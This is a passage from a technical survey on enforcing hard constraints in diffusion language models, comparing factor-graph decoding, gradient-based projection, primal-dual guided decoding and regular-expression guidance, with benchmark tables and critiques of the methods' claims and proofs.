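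Keeping the stack separate doesn't always remove the exponential growth either. If a grammar allows two kinds of bracket to nest freely, 32 tokens can lead to more than four billion different stacks. Chart parsing works better for such grammars. JSON schemas usually specify which objects can go inside which, so far fewer stacks are possible.

Chart parsing has no such advantage for unordered fields. Cao and colleagues prove that even a context-free grammar for $k$ required fields in any order grows exponentially in size with $k$.

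### Links between distant words

Some rules connect particular positions, however far apart they are. For example, a form may have to repeat a customer number, or a meeting may have to avoid another meeting's time. Su and Zhang represent such rules as a factor graph in a decoder called FactorDLM. Each position is a node, and each relation has a small table of allowed combinations.

The main example is a copy rule: a text gives $k$ answers, each A, B, C or D, then repeats them in the same order. An automaton that reads from left to right has to store all the answers before it reaches the copies, so it needs at least $4^k$ states, or 1,048,576 for ten answers. A context-free grammar for this rule also grows exponentially with $k$, because the links between the answers and their copies cross, as in "abcabc". Grammars can easily make the second half of a text mirror the first, as in "abccba",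 because those links nest like brackets.

The factor graph needs only $k$ tables of 16 entries, one for each pair of an answer and its copy. Suppose the first answer has a penalty of 1 for A and 2 for B, while its copy has a penalty of 4 for A and 1 for B. Choosing the lower penalty at each position gives A for the answer and B for the copy, which breaks the rule that they must match. Adding the penalties gives 5 for A and 3 for B, so both positions should hold B. Each other answer and its copy form an equally small problem.

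When positions have several links, FactorDLM removes the positions one at a time. Before removing a position, it records that position's best value for every combination of values its neighbours (the positions linked to it) can take. This links the neighbours to each other, so later tables can be larger. The width $w$ is the largest number of neighbours that any position has when the algorithm removes it. If each position has $d$ possible values, the largest table has up to $d^{w+1}$ entries. The copy rule has a width of one, which gives $4^2 = 16$ entries.

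The same method can find the best text, draw from the conditioned distribution or list the best few texts. Su and Zhang also treat an automaton as a chain-shaped factor graph, so they can combine it with relations between distant words. In one test, each JSON record had to declare some users and then refer to them correctly. When only an automaton enforced the format, 64% to 73% of records contained a broken reference. Adding the relations made every record valid.

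Across nine benchmarks and three masked models, all of FactorDLM's outputs satisfied every stated rule, while unconstrained decoding produced valid outputs 0% to 79% of the time. Enforcing the rules increased decoding time by 0.4% to 6.9%. With ten copied answers, Mündler and colleagues' grammar engine needed a 44-megabyte grammar and 8.2 seconds per check, while FactorDLM handled 32 copied answers.

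Valid outputs were not always correct. In one task, which asked for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, FactorDLM's most probable valid expressions were right at most 1.4% of the time, while random guessing would be right 1.0% of the time. FactorDLM solved all 900 of the 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, but the rules and given digits leave only one solution to each puzzle. Su and Zhang got the same score when they replaced the model's predictions with equal probabilities.

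The method currently suits forms and puzzles better than prose, because most positions are limited to a short list of values and no stretch of free text can be longer than three tokens.

### Where exact projection stops

The most efficient representation depends on the rule, and a factor graph is sometimes the wrong choice. Suppose 20 yes-or-no answers must include an even number of yeses. An automaton needs only two states, for even and odd, while a direct factor needs a table over all 20 answers, with about a million entries.

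Another example is a rule that ten positions must contain the ten digits in some order. As with unordered JSON fields, an automaton needs one state for each set of digits already seen, which makes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states. Removing positions from the factor graph produces a table with $10^{10}$ entries. Neither representation is practical for long lists.

For that rule, finding the nearest text is much easier than sampling. It is an assignment problem, like placing several keywords, so standard algorithms solve it quickly. Exact conditioning requires the total probability of all the permitted orders, which is the permanent of a matrix, and no known algorithm computes that in polynomial time.

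FactorDLM estimates the size of its tables before it starts and rejects any problem whose tables would exceed its limit. It rejected 110 of 1,483 puzzles about placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. All 110 had 10 × 10 boards with eight or nine queens still to place, and would have needed tables of 100 million to a billion entries. It also rejected 56 of the 140 artificial problems in a separate grid of increasing size and width.

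Listing every permitted text can sometimes make a constraint manageable when it looks too large to represent. Dang and Ermon left the row, column and box rules out of their Sudoku automaton because they would have made it exponentially larger, and their method solved 92.4% of the puzzles with Dream. But there are only 288 valid 4 × 4 grids, and Su and Zhang built an automaton for all of them with 502 states. Listing also worked for trip planning, where the factor graph was too large for seven cities but no trip had more than 108 possible itineraries. An ordinary 9 × 9 Sudoku has more than $10^{21}$ valid grids, which is too many to list.

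How much computation a rule requires depends on how much information an algorithm must store about some positions in order to choose the others. Non-convexity doesn't explain the differences between rules, because the permitted texts form a non-convex set in every example here. Suppose one rule requires the second half of a list of yes-or-no answers to copy the first half, and another requires the number of yeses to be even. With two answers, both rules permit only "no no" and "yes yes", so their feasible sets are identical. With 20 answers, an automaton for the copy rule needs at least 1,024 states, while an automaton for the even-number rule still needs two.

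When every known representation is too large, the sampler has to approximate. For graphs beyond their limit, Su and Zhang suggest loopy belief propagation, which repeatedly updates the estimate for each position using the estimates for the positions linked to it. The final text may still break the rule.

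## What happens when the projection is approximated by gradient steps?

Exact projection works when an algorithm can break a rule into small parts, but some rules can't be broken up this way. For example, a company may want only texts that a neural network rates below a certain toxicity level. The rating can depend on every word at once, so no practical automaton or grammar describes the texts that pass. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe point out that projection onto a nonlinear constraint usually has no formula, so an iterative solver has to approximate it.

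*Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, by Cardei, Christopher and colleagues, adapts Projected Diffusion Models to text and approximates the projection with gradient steps. The method changes token probabilities, not embeddings. The experiments used only discrete models, namely MDLM, which corrupts text by masking tokens, and UDLM, which replaces them with random tokens. Plaid, a continuous model, also computes token probabilities at each step, so a continuous sampler could in principle use the same method.

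### From a projection to a loop of gradient steps

Let $p$ be the network's per-position prediction and $L$ the set of permitted strings. The method looks for the closest prediction $y$ whose most probable string obeys the rule:

$$\text{minimise } \mathrm{KL}(p, y) \quad \text{subject to } \arg\max(y) \in L,$$

where $\arg\max$ picks the most probable token at each position.

For a ban on a single token, the solution is the same as with Euclidean distance. It averages the probabilities of the banned token and its closest rival, then adds a tiny margin in the rival's favor. The banned token stays almost as probable as its rival, so the ban holds only if the sampler then picks the most probable token, as Cardei and colleagues assume.

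A toxicity classifier allows no such formula, so the solver has to follow gradients. Because picking the most probable token gives no useful gradient, the method replaces that choice with a smooth version called the Gumbel-softmax:

$$\phi(v) = \frac{\exp\big((\log y(v) + \xi_v)/T\big)}{\sum_u \exp\big((\log y(u) + \xi_u)/T\big)}$$

Here $\xi_v$ is noise from the Gumbel distribution, which imitates drawing a token at random. The temperature $T$ controls how close the result is to a single token. Without the noise, a temperature of 0.5 turns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into (0.78, 0.20, 0.02), and a temperature of 0.1 gives the first token 99.9% of the weight. The classifier scores this blend of tokens, so a small change in $y$ now changes the score.

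Let $\Delta(y)$ be the amount by which the score exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't. The solver minimises an augmented Lagrangian, which adds two penalties to the distance:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, y) + \lambda\,\Delta(y) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\Delta(y)^2$$

It then repeats three updates until the most probable string passes:

1. Take several gradient steps on $y$ with $\lambda$ and $\mu$ fixed.
2. Decode the most probable string and add $\mu$ times its violation to $\lambda$.
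3. Multiply $\mu$ by a constant greater than 1, up to a maximum.

In the gradient, the violation has a weight of $\lambda + \mu\Delta$. Suppose the violation stays at 0.2, $\lambda$ starts at 0, and $\mu$ starts at 1 and doubles every round. Over the first four rounds, the weight is 0.2, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.0. Eventually, reducing the violation matters more than staying close to the model's prediction.

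In the toxicity experiment, the solver could run up to 1,000 rounds of 10 gradient steps each, so one projection could take 10,000 steps. If the loop ends because the decoded string passes, that string satisfies the constraint as the classifier measures it, whatever the shape of the feasible set. But the gradient steps can get stuck before they find such a string, and the string they find may not be the nearest one that passes.

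### Toxicity

The toxicity experiment used an MDLM with 110 million parameters to continue 1,000 toxic prompts. The classifier was GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, which Cardei and colleagues fine-tuned on a collection of toxic comments. It scores each text from 0 to 1. They tested three limits and measured running time in a separate benchmark:

| Toxicity limit | Violations, base model | Violations, projected | Mean perplexity | Median time | Mean time |
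|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 46.7 | 4.5 s | 4.6 s |
| 0.75 | 17.2% | 0% | 54.9 | 9.6 s | 64 s |
| 0.50 | 23.2% | 0% | 59.4 | 9.6 s | 231 s |
| 0.25 | 32.1% | 0% | 61.6 | 9.7 s | 401 s |

At the strictest limit, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 broke the rule 34.9% of the time, and GPT-2 broke it 33.2% of the time. PPLM, which steers GPT-2 with a classifier's gradients, reduced GPT-2's rate to 16.1%.

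The same classifier seems to have both guided the projection and scored the results. Gradient steps can exploit a classifier's mistakes, so people might still find some of the samples toxic even though the classifier rated none above the limit. Zero failures in 1,000 samples is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

The projection increased perplexity by 17% to 32%, but it did not lower coherence, which another language model graded from 0 to 100. The projected texts scored 20.2 to 20.9 and the unconstrained ones 20.0. These scores are low compared with 42.7 for GPT-2 and 57.1 for Llama, so the base model's text had little coherence for the projection to reduce.

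Most texts needed little correction, so the median time only doubled. At the strictest limit, three quarters of the samples took less than 12 seconds, so the slowest quarter must have averaged about 26 minutes for the overall mean to be 401 seconds. The research group's later overview, *Constrained Discrete Diffusion for Language, Chemistry, and Code*, calls the overhead negligible, which is hard to reconcile with a mean time 87 times the base model's. PPLM slowed GPT-2 by a similar factor.

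Cardei and colleagues also tried 36 combinations of solver settings on 200 samples each. Every sample met the limit, but mean perplexity ranged from 54 to 126 across the combinations. The limit still held when the sampler started projecting late or projected less often, as we would expect if feasibility depends mainly on the last projections.

### Synthetic accessibility

The best test of the gradient loop came from chemistry. UDLM generated small molecules as SMILES strings, with a limit on their synthetic accessibility score, which is higher for molecules that are harder to make. The usual program for computing this score has no gradients, so Cardei and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to imitate it and used that model's gradients in the projection. They measured violations with a separate, external scorer, so errors in the GPT-2 model's estimates could have shown up as violations.

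| Accessibility limit | Violations, base model | Violations, projected | Valid molecules, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 89.4% | 0% | 353 |
| 3.5 | 88.0% | 0% | 863 |
| 4.0 | 58.1% | 0% | 936 |
| 4.5 | 37.8% | 0% | 938 |

The violation rates in the third column exclude invalid strings, so they don't reflect the drop from 895 valid molecules with the base model to 353 with projection at the strictest limit. Only about 95 of the base model's valid molecules met that limit, though, so projection still produced almost four times as many usable ones. The average drug-likeness score of the valid molecules also rose from 0.47 to 0.63.

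The projection enforced the accessibility score but left the grammar of SMILES to the model, and the drop in valid molecules shows the risk of doing so. An exact decoder could have enforced the grammar.

### Projections that need no gradient steps

*Constrained Discrete Diffusion* reports zero violations in all its experiments, but it didn't use the gradient loop for three of its five kinds of constraint.

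One of these rules required molecules that were not in the training set. The projection for this rule is an exact search. For each string, the search adds up the gaps in probability between the most probable token at each position and the token the string has there. It checks strings in order from the smallest total gap and stops at the first one that isn't in the database. Suppose "AA" is in the database, and "B" trails "A" by 0.2 at the first position and by 0.1 at the second. The search tries "AB" next, with a total gap of 0.1, and then "BA" if "AB" is also in the database. The database is finite, so the search must end if any new string exists.

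This cost isn't the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the result can differ from the projection defined above. For example, one change across a gap of 0.3 has a lower cost than two changes across gaps of 0.2. But if the two tokens have a combined probability of 0.9 at each position, the single change has the larger divergence, 0.051 compared with 0.045 for the pair.

With UDLM, a model with 92 million parameters, 61.5% of valid molecules were copies of known ones. The search removed all the copies and increased the number of valid new molecules from 345 to 511. Drug-likeness barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.45.

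The other two rules concerned text, and the base model was a 169-million-parameter MDLM:

| Task | Violations, base model | Violations, projected | Perplexity, base model | Perplexity, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting | 54.5% | 0% | 16.9 | 17.9 |
| Word position | 97.5% | 0% | 21.9 | 26.6 |

The first task was to output the number of times a letter occurs in a word. An ordinary program counts the letters, and the projection makes the correct number the most probable token. The zero error rate therefore measures whether the system can insert a known answer, not whether the model can count. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, which were not given the answer, were wrong 5.0% and 9.1% of the time.

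The second task required a particular word at a particular place, as in the earlier "mankind" example. The projection decodes the current text, finds the tokens at that place and raises the probability of the required word with a formula. A language model graded the sentences 65.1 out of 100, up from 34.8 without projection. Fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama both failed more than 93% of the time. This task gives better evidence for projection during sampling because the model still has to write a sentence around the word.

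Some of the same researchers have since extended the use of search. According to the overview, local projection isn't enough for some properties of a whole sequence, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Search-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models for Constrained Generation* (2026), by Ta, Cardei and colleagues, therefore starts from the model's prediction at each denoising step, searches for a better candidate, and unmasks some of that candidate's tokens. The search needs only a score or a yes-or-no check, not a gradient. It reduces violations but can't guarantee a permitted string unless it covers every possibility.

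### The convergence theorem

Cardei and colleagues also offer a theorem for prox-regular sets, whose nearest points are unique close to the set. Let $d_t$ be the distance from the feasible set just before the projection at one denoising step, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and let $d_s$ be the same distance at the next step. The theorem states that

$$d_s \le (1-\alpha_t)\,d_t + \alpha_{t+1}^2 G^2,$$

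where $\alpha_t$ is proportional to the step size and $G$ is the greatest length of the score. If $\alpha$ stays at 0.1 and $G$ is 1, the bound falls towards 0.1 but never reaches zero.

The theorem assumes an exact projection at every step, but the gradient loop only approximates one. An exact projection would make the output feasible even without the theorem.

The preprint's proof also has serious gaps. It uses formulas for the gradient of squared Euclidean distance, which don't hold for Kullback–Leibler divergence. Near the end it drops a term that would change the factor $1-\alpha_t$ to 1, and with that factor the bound no longer shows any progress towards the set. The final inequality also bounds the earlier distance by the later one, the reverse of what the theorem states.

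Nor does the theorem's assumption hold for a rule as simple as "this token must not be the most probable". Suppose there are three tokens, the rule bans the first, and ties are allowed. The prediction (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is then permitted. Now move a little towards the banned token, keeping the other two equal:

$$\left(\tfrac13 + 2\epsilon,\; \tfrac13 - \epsilon,\; \tfrac13 - \epsilon\right)$$

The smallest correction averages the banned token's probability with that of one rival, and either rival will do. The two nearest permitted predictions are therefore

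$$\left(\tfrac13 + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2},\; \tfrac13 + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2},\; \tfrac13 - \epsilon\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\tfrac13 + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2},\; \tfrac13 - \epsilon,\; \tfrac13 + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\right).$$

For example, (0.36, 0.32, 0.32) is equally close to (0.34, 0.34, 0.32) and (0.34, 0.32, 0.34), about $2.1\epsilon$ from each in Euclidean distance. Since $\epsilon$ can be as small as we like, ties occur arbitrarily close to the permitted set. The set therefore has zero reach, and it isn't prox-regular at the corner where all three probabilities are equal. Kullback–Leibler projection gives the same two points.

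With two tokens, the problem disappears, because the permitted set is the segment where the banned token has a probability of at most one half. With three or more, requiring a margin between the top two probabilities moves the corner but doesn't remove it. The theorem limits the step size to $\beta/(2G^2)$, where $\beta$ measures how far a point can be from the set and still be guaranteed a unique nearest point in it. The corner would force $\beta$ to be zero, so the step size would also be zero and the sampler couldn't move.

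Such ties do little harm in practice because both nearest predictions satisfy the rule, but they mean we can't use the theorem to explain why the method works on a token ban.

The assumption does hold if the feasible set contains only the permitted strings, with every probability equal to 0 or 1. Two strings that differ in one token are $\sqrt2$ apart, so the reach is at least $\sqrt2/2 \approx 0.71$. But early predictions can be much farther than this from every string. For a text with 64 positions, a prediction that is nearly uniform over a large vocabulary at each position is about $\sqrt{64} = 8$ from every string. Even a prediction that gives the right token 90% and one other token 10% at every position is 1.13 from the correct string.

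The evidence for this method therefore comes from experiments. With two learned scorers, the gradient loop found a passing string every time, though sometimes only after a very long run. The theorem doesn't show that the loop will find a passing string for another scorer, or that the string it finds will be close to the model's prediction.

### Adjusting the token scores with a formula

Primal-Dual Guided Decoding, which Tomasi and colleagues used to put ocean words into stories, replaces the inner loop with a formula. Each token $v$ has a fixed contribution $b(v)$, such as 1 for an ocean word and 0 for any other word. In a molecule, it could be an atom's mass. The expected total contribution must be at least $R$. The sampler multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\lambda b(v)}$ and rescales.

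It updates the weight $\lambda$ once per denoising step. If it has filled $m$ of $n$ positions and their contributions add up to $S$, the new weight is

$$\lambda = \lambda_0 \exp\!\left(-\eta\left(S - \frac{mR}{n}\right)\right),$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\eta$ controls how strongly the sampler reacts. Suppose a story of 256 tokens needs ten ocean words and the sampler has filled 64 positions. It should have 2.5 ocean words by then. If it has only one and $\eta = 2$, the weight rises to about 20 times its starting value. If it has four, the weight falls to about a twentieth.

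Tomasi and colleagues compared this with their own run of Constrained Discrete Diffusion on the same base models. Besides the ocean stories, they tested molecules with a weight of at least 350 and playlists in a requested genre. The playlist figures give the share of tracks in that genre:

| Method | Stories | Molecules | Playlist tracks | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.5% | 29.4% | 1.1% | 1.00 |
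| Fixed $\lambda$ | 81.9% | 41.4% | 1.7% | 1.03 |
| Constrained Discrete Diffusion | 38.0% | 42.2% | 9.2% | 7.28 |
| Primal-Dual Guided Decoding | 92.1% | 48.5% | 9.3% | 1.03 |

The results for Constrained Discrete Diffusion are far from the zero violations in the original experiments. The tasks differed, but a shorter loop is probably part of the reason. For molecules, Tomasi and colleagues used 5 rounds of 10 gradient steps, while Cardei and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 rounds of 100. A loop that stops early can leave the string in violation, so the method's reliability depends on how much computation the user allows.

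Primal-Dual Guided Decoding raised the perplexity of the stories only slightly, from 24.7 for the base model to 25.3. It did more harm to the molecules, lowering the share of valid strings from 59.9% to 49.9%, while Constrained Discrete Diffusion kept it at 59.7%. About 97% of the valid molecules met the weight target that the method was enforcing, so most of the remaining failures were violations of SMILES grammar.

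The formula is fast because each token's contribution is known in advance and the total is their sum. It can't directly express a toxicity rating or a grammar, where a token's effect depends on the other tokens.

Its guarantee is also weaker than a hard constraint. Tomasi and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\eta+1}{b_{\max} - R/n},$$

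where $b_{\max}$ is the largest contribution of any token. A surplus in one text can cancel a shortfall in another. With $\eta = 1$, the stories averaged 10.5 ocean words, which is above the target, yet 32.4% of them had fewer than ten.

A more aggressive version compares the current count with the full target from the start, instead of with the share due by that point. With $\eta$ at 0.5 or more, all 1,000 stories passed, but they averaged more than 21 ocean words, over twice the requirement. In a separate test with LLaDA-8B, every story passed too, but the added weight made the model repeat itself more, and some outputs turned into long runs of the word "ocean".

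## Can guidance replace projection in continuous text models?

Guidance adds a gradient to each sampling step instead of searching for the nearest permitted string. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax*, by Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, uses guidance to make text match a regular expression, in a system called Diffinity, which runs on Plaid. Most, but not all, of Diffinity's outputs match the expression.

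### Plaid's token guidance

Image generators often use classifier guidance. A separate network, the classifier, learns to estimate from a noisy state whether the finished image will have a certain property, and the sampler follows the gradient of that estimate. Gulrajani and Hashimoto needed no classifier for Plaid, because its network already outputs a probability for every token at every position. Their token guidance builds simple goals from these probabilities:

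- For a phrase at a set place, it multiplies the probabilities of the phrase's tokens.
- For a token anywhere in the text, it adds up the token's probabilities over all positions.
- To avoid something, it subtracts the probability of that thing from one.

The user can also give a token extra weight. Gulrajani and Hashimoto show selected samples that begin "Let's talk about law and medicine". Weighting "law" fivefold led to a passage about a judge, while weighting "medicine" fivefold led to one about medical data.

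Summing a token's probabilities over all positions doesn't give the probability that the token appears. If "refund" has probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 at three positions, the sum is 0.6, but the chance of at least one "refund" is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.50$. The sum also keeps rising after the word has appeared once, so following the gradient encourages repetition. Token guidance also can't express an ordering rule, such as requiring "orange" to come after "apple".

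### The guided update

Diffinity replaces these separate goals with the acceptance probability $Z$, the total probability that the current per-position prediction gives to permitted strings. Each sampling step becomes

$$z_{\text{next}} = \mu(z_t) + \gamma s^2\,\nabla_{z_t} \log Z(z_t) + s\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\mu(z_t)$ is the mean of Plaid's ordinary next state, $s$ is the size of the fresh noise $\varepsilon$, and the guidance scale $\gamma$ controls the strength of the push.

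The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If $L$ is the set of permitted strings, then

$$\nabla_z \log p(z \mid L) = \nabla_z \log p(z) + \nabla_z \log P(L \mid z).$$

Plaid supplies the first term on the right, and $Z$ stands in for $P(L \mid z)$ in the second. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives Bayes' rule, and a larger value gives the evidence more weight than Bayes' rule does. If one state has three times the acceptance probability of another, guidance favours it by a factor of 3 when $\gamma = 1$ and $3^{2.5}$, or about 16, when $\gamma = 2.5$.

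To compute $Z$, Diffinity uses one transition matrix per position, as Dang and Ermon's sampler does. Multiplying the matrices in order gives the probability of being in each state after each token. For the earlier "cat"/"cut" rule, the result is:

| Tokens read | Start | "c" | "ca" | "cu" | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0 |
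| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |

The final 0.28 is the sum of "cat" (0.105) and "cut" (0.175). Each row adds up to less than the one before because forbidden tokens have no transition, so their probability isn't carried forward.

The calculation uses only multiplication and addition, so software can differentiate it automatically. The gradient of $\log Z$ with respect to a token's score (its value before softmax) is the token's conditioned probability minus its predicted probability. At the second position, "u" has a conditioned probability of $0.175/0.28 = 0.625$ and a predicted probability of 0.5, so its gradient is +0.125. The gradient for "a" is $0.375 - 0.3 = +0.075$, and the gradients for the other tokens sum to −0.2.

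Guidance therefore pushes the prediction towards the same conditioned distribution that exact projection reaches in one step. But Diffinity can't set the token scores directly. It has to backpropagate the gradient through Plaid's network and adjust the noisy vectors, so the next prediction may change by more or less than intended.

### Matching the automaton to the tokeniser

A word can be split into tokens in several ways, so the automaton has to accept all of them. If it accepted "cat" only as "ca" followed by "t", the guidance would push the model away from "c" followed by "at".

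Like DINGO, Diffinity runs a character-level automaton over every token in the vocabulary and adds a transition for each token that the automaton can read in full. It then deletes the transitions for single characters that aren't tokens. The resulting automaton accepts each valid token sequence by exactly one path, so $Z$ counts it once.

These automata can be large even when the rule is short. A wildcard, which allows any text, needs a transition for almost every token, and Plaid has 32,000 tokens. The smallest automaton in the tests had 71,735 transitions. Some rules about two ordinary words needed more transitions than a complicated JSON schema, because the schema allows few tokens at each point.

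### Tests on 180 rules

Kim and colleagues tested 70 rules for JSON objects and 110 rules about common English words chosen at random. For the JSON rules, they started with 100 JSON schemas and removed 10 that regular expressions can't describe and 20 whose automata were too large. Every output from Plaid had 64 tokens, and $\gamma$ was 2.5.

The main comparisons were GPT-2 with the Guidance library, which filters tokens from left to right and has nothing to do with guidance in diffusion models, and LLaDA-8B with DINGO. The table gives the share of outputs that obeyed the rule:

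| Rule | GPT-2 Large, filtered | LLaDA with DINGO | Diffinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON object that fits a schema | 77.0% | 63.3% | 68.4% |
| Word at a set place from the start | 43.5% | 100% | 95.7% |
| Word at a set place from the end | 17.5% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Two words in any order | 3.2% | 99.8% | 92.5% |
| Two words, with one to three between them | 0.5% | 100% | 85.5% |
| Two words in a set order | 3.5% | 95.5% | 93.8% |
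| A word of a set length | 89.5% | 100% | 95.0% |

The abstract's claim that Diffinity is more successful than left-to-right constrained decoding holds only for the word rules. On JSON, all three sizes of GPT-2 did better, with success rates between 75.3% and 79.3%.

GPT-2's failures on the word rules come mostly from the length limit. Suppose the second word must be "cat". If the model gives "cat" a low probability after its first word, it can keep adding letters to that word until it runs out of tokens. The filter allows each addition because "cat" could still follow. A filter that counted the remaining tokens would prevent this, though the text might be poor. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against left-to-right generation.

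Retrying helps Diffinity less than its average success rate of 68.4% suggests. For 8.6% of the JSON schemas, all ten attempts failed. This would almost never happen if every schema had the average success rate, so the failures are concentrated in a few difficult schemas.

For rules requiring words at the start, at the end or anywhere, Diffinity succeeded 95.0% of the time, averaged from the results in the paper's table, compared with 59.4% for Plaid's token guidance at the same guidance scale. The paper gives Diffinity's rate as 92.9%, but that seems to be the average over all the word rules.

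### Padding around the JSON

Plaid always fills all 64 positions, and it rarely marks the end of a text. Only 5.1% of its unguided samples contain an end-of-text marker. The main JSON test therefore allowed any text before and after the object, while GPT-2 had to write the object alone. Stricter versions of the rule lowered Diffinity's success rate:

| What the 64 tokens may contain | Valid outputs | Schemas with a valid output in ten |
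|---|---|---|
| Any text, the object, any text | 68.4% | 91.4% |
| The object, an end marker, any text | 56.8% | 86.5% |
| The object, then only end markers | 33.6% | 68.8% |

The second version is closest to ordinary use, where a program discards everything after the first end marker. By that standard, Diffinity scores about 20 percentage points lower than GPT-2 on JSON.

Diffinity might work better with a stronger base model than Plaid, which has worse likelihood than the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on all six benchmarks that Gulrajani and Hashimoto used. Sigma, a much larger model from Yang and colleagues, also predicts token probabilities and picks the most probable token at each position after the last step. Diffinity's update should therefore work on Sigma too, with the automaton's state carried from one block to the next, but there seems to be no published test.

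Faster models may be harder to guide because guidance would have fewer chances to correct the text. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) reduces sampling in Plaid-type models to a few steps or even one, whereas Diffinity used 256 steps for JSON and 1,024 for the word rules.

### The effect on text quality

Kim and colleagues measured perplexity with Llama 3.1 8B and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate fluency out of 100. On the word rules, Diffinity had a perplexity of 60.0 and a fluency of 35.8, compared with 61.6 and 46.0 for unguided Plaid. The loss of fluency is more than a fifth of Plaid's score, though Kim and colleagues call it relatively low. Some of the loss may come from the rules, since a sentence with two random words at a set distance can easily sound odd.

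Stronger guidance made the text satisfy the constraints more often but had mixed effects on quality. Raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 2.5 increased JSON success from 30.4% to 68.4%. On the word rules, perplexity improved from 73.6 to 60.0 while fluency fell from 39.4 to 35.8. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong guidance keeps the sampler from drifting into invalid text and then needing large corrections. This is hard to check, and *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026) notes that researchers still don't fully understand why guidance works at all.

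Another possibility is that the guided text became more predictable without becoming better. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) warns that perplexity can reward repetition, and *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) shows that collapsed output gets the best possible score. For example, ten Diffinity outputs that failed the word-length rule repeated the same phrases and had an excellent perplexity of 19.6 but a fluency of 1.0.

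LLaDA with DINGO wrote mostly nonsense on the word rules. Its perplexity rose from 23.9 without constraints to 222.8 with them, and its fluency was between 3.4 and 4.0 on every kind of rule. Exact enforcement doesn't always do this much damage. When Dang and Ermon sampled from LLaDA's conditioned predictions, greedy accuracy improved in nine of ten task settings and fell only from 49.6% to 49.2% in the tenth. Their prompts described the desired output, while the word rules here were arbitrary. DINGO also always takes the most probable string. Kim and colleagues didn't test which of these differences matters.

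They did run a small test of whether Diffinity keeps the model's preferences. Each of three rules allowed a sentence with a given opening or one that began with "It". The openings became less and less likely:

| Opening | Ratio to "It" under Llama | Diffinity | GPT-2 Small, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 10.1 | 169 to 30 | 110 to 90 |
| "The first" | 0.11 | 5 to 176 | 126 to 74 |
| "The first rule of Fight Club is" | 0.000001 | 0 to 180 | 112 to 88 |

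The filter chooses between "The" and "It" before the rest of the opening affects the probabilities, so GPT-2's ratio hardly changes. Diffinity uses the whole sentence, and its ratios follow the trend. But the first two, 5.6 and 0.03, are well below Llama's, and Plaid's own probabilities may differ from Llama's.

### Trained classifiers and running costs

Calculating $Z$ exactly matters a great deal. Kim and colleagues also trained three classifiers on the same rules they would be tested on, using about 240,000 examples. The best one scored a valid example higher than an invalid one 81% of the time. Yet with guidance from it, only 2.3% of the outputs for the word rules were valid, and none of the JSON outputs were.

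The guidance raised the classifier's average score from 0.4 to 0.6. But a text that looks more like JSON can still be missing a bracket, which may barely change the classifier's score even though the automaton gives that text a probability of zero.

Diffinity usually takes two to three times as long as unguided Plaid. With the smallest automaton, one sample took 73.6 seconds instead of 33.3. The time grows roughly linearly with the number of transitions, because every step sums probabilities over all of them. With more than three million transitions, the matrices can use more memory than Plaid itself. Kim and colleagues expect better data structures to reduce the overhead by a factor of 10 to 100.

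### Why guidance can't guarantee a valid string

Guidance shifts the mean of the next state by a finite amount, but the sampler then adds Gaussian noise, which can move the state any distance. Suppose the rule requires the token +1 in the toy language, whose cells meet at 0. If the last noisy step has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the vector lands in the wrong cell 16% of the time. Shifting the mean up by 0.1 reduces this to 2.3%, and shifting it by 0.2 reduces it to 0.1%. Projection onto the correct cell reduces it to zero, which no finite shift can do.

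The guidance also doesn't match the decoder. $Z$ is the probability that independent draws from the prediction obey the rule, but Diffinity's decoder picks the most probable token at each position. Suppose the rule bans "very very" and "very" has a probability of 0.6 at both of two positions. Then $Z = 1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$, yet the decoder always outputs the banned phrase. $Z$ can also be low when the decoder's output obeys the rule. In the "cat"/"cut" example, $Z$ is only 0.28, but the decoder outputs "cut" as long as "t" is the most probable third letter.

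### Is the acceptance probability exact?

Kim and colleagues describe $Z$ as exactly the probability that the finished text will obey the rule, given the current noisy state. This would be true if the tokens were independent given that state, but they usually aren't.

Suppose a model has learned only the texts "ab" and "ba", which are equally common. At the start of sampling, the state is pure noise, so the network predicts "a" and "b" with probability one half at each position. $Z$ is then 0.5 both for a rule that permits only "ab" and "ba", which the finished text is certain to satisfy, and for a rule that permits only "aa" and "bb", which it is certain to violate. The gradient is zero in both cases.

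The error shrinks during sampling as one text becomes much more likely than the others. Once the state makes "ab" 95% likely and "ba" 5% likely, $Z$ for the first rule is $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, closer to the true value of 1. But $Z$ can be badly wrong early in sampling, when guidance can change the text most.

The missing correlations are central to how continuous models generate text. Dieleman explains in *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) that a continuous model, unlike a masked one, can in theory capture every correlation even in a single step. Its noisy vectors can jointly settle on "ab" or "ba", although the per-position predictions never show the link between positions.

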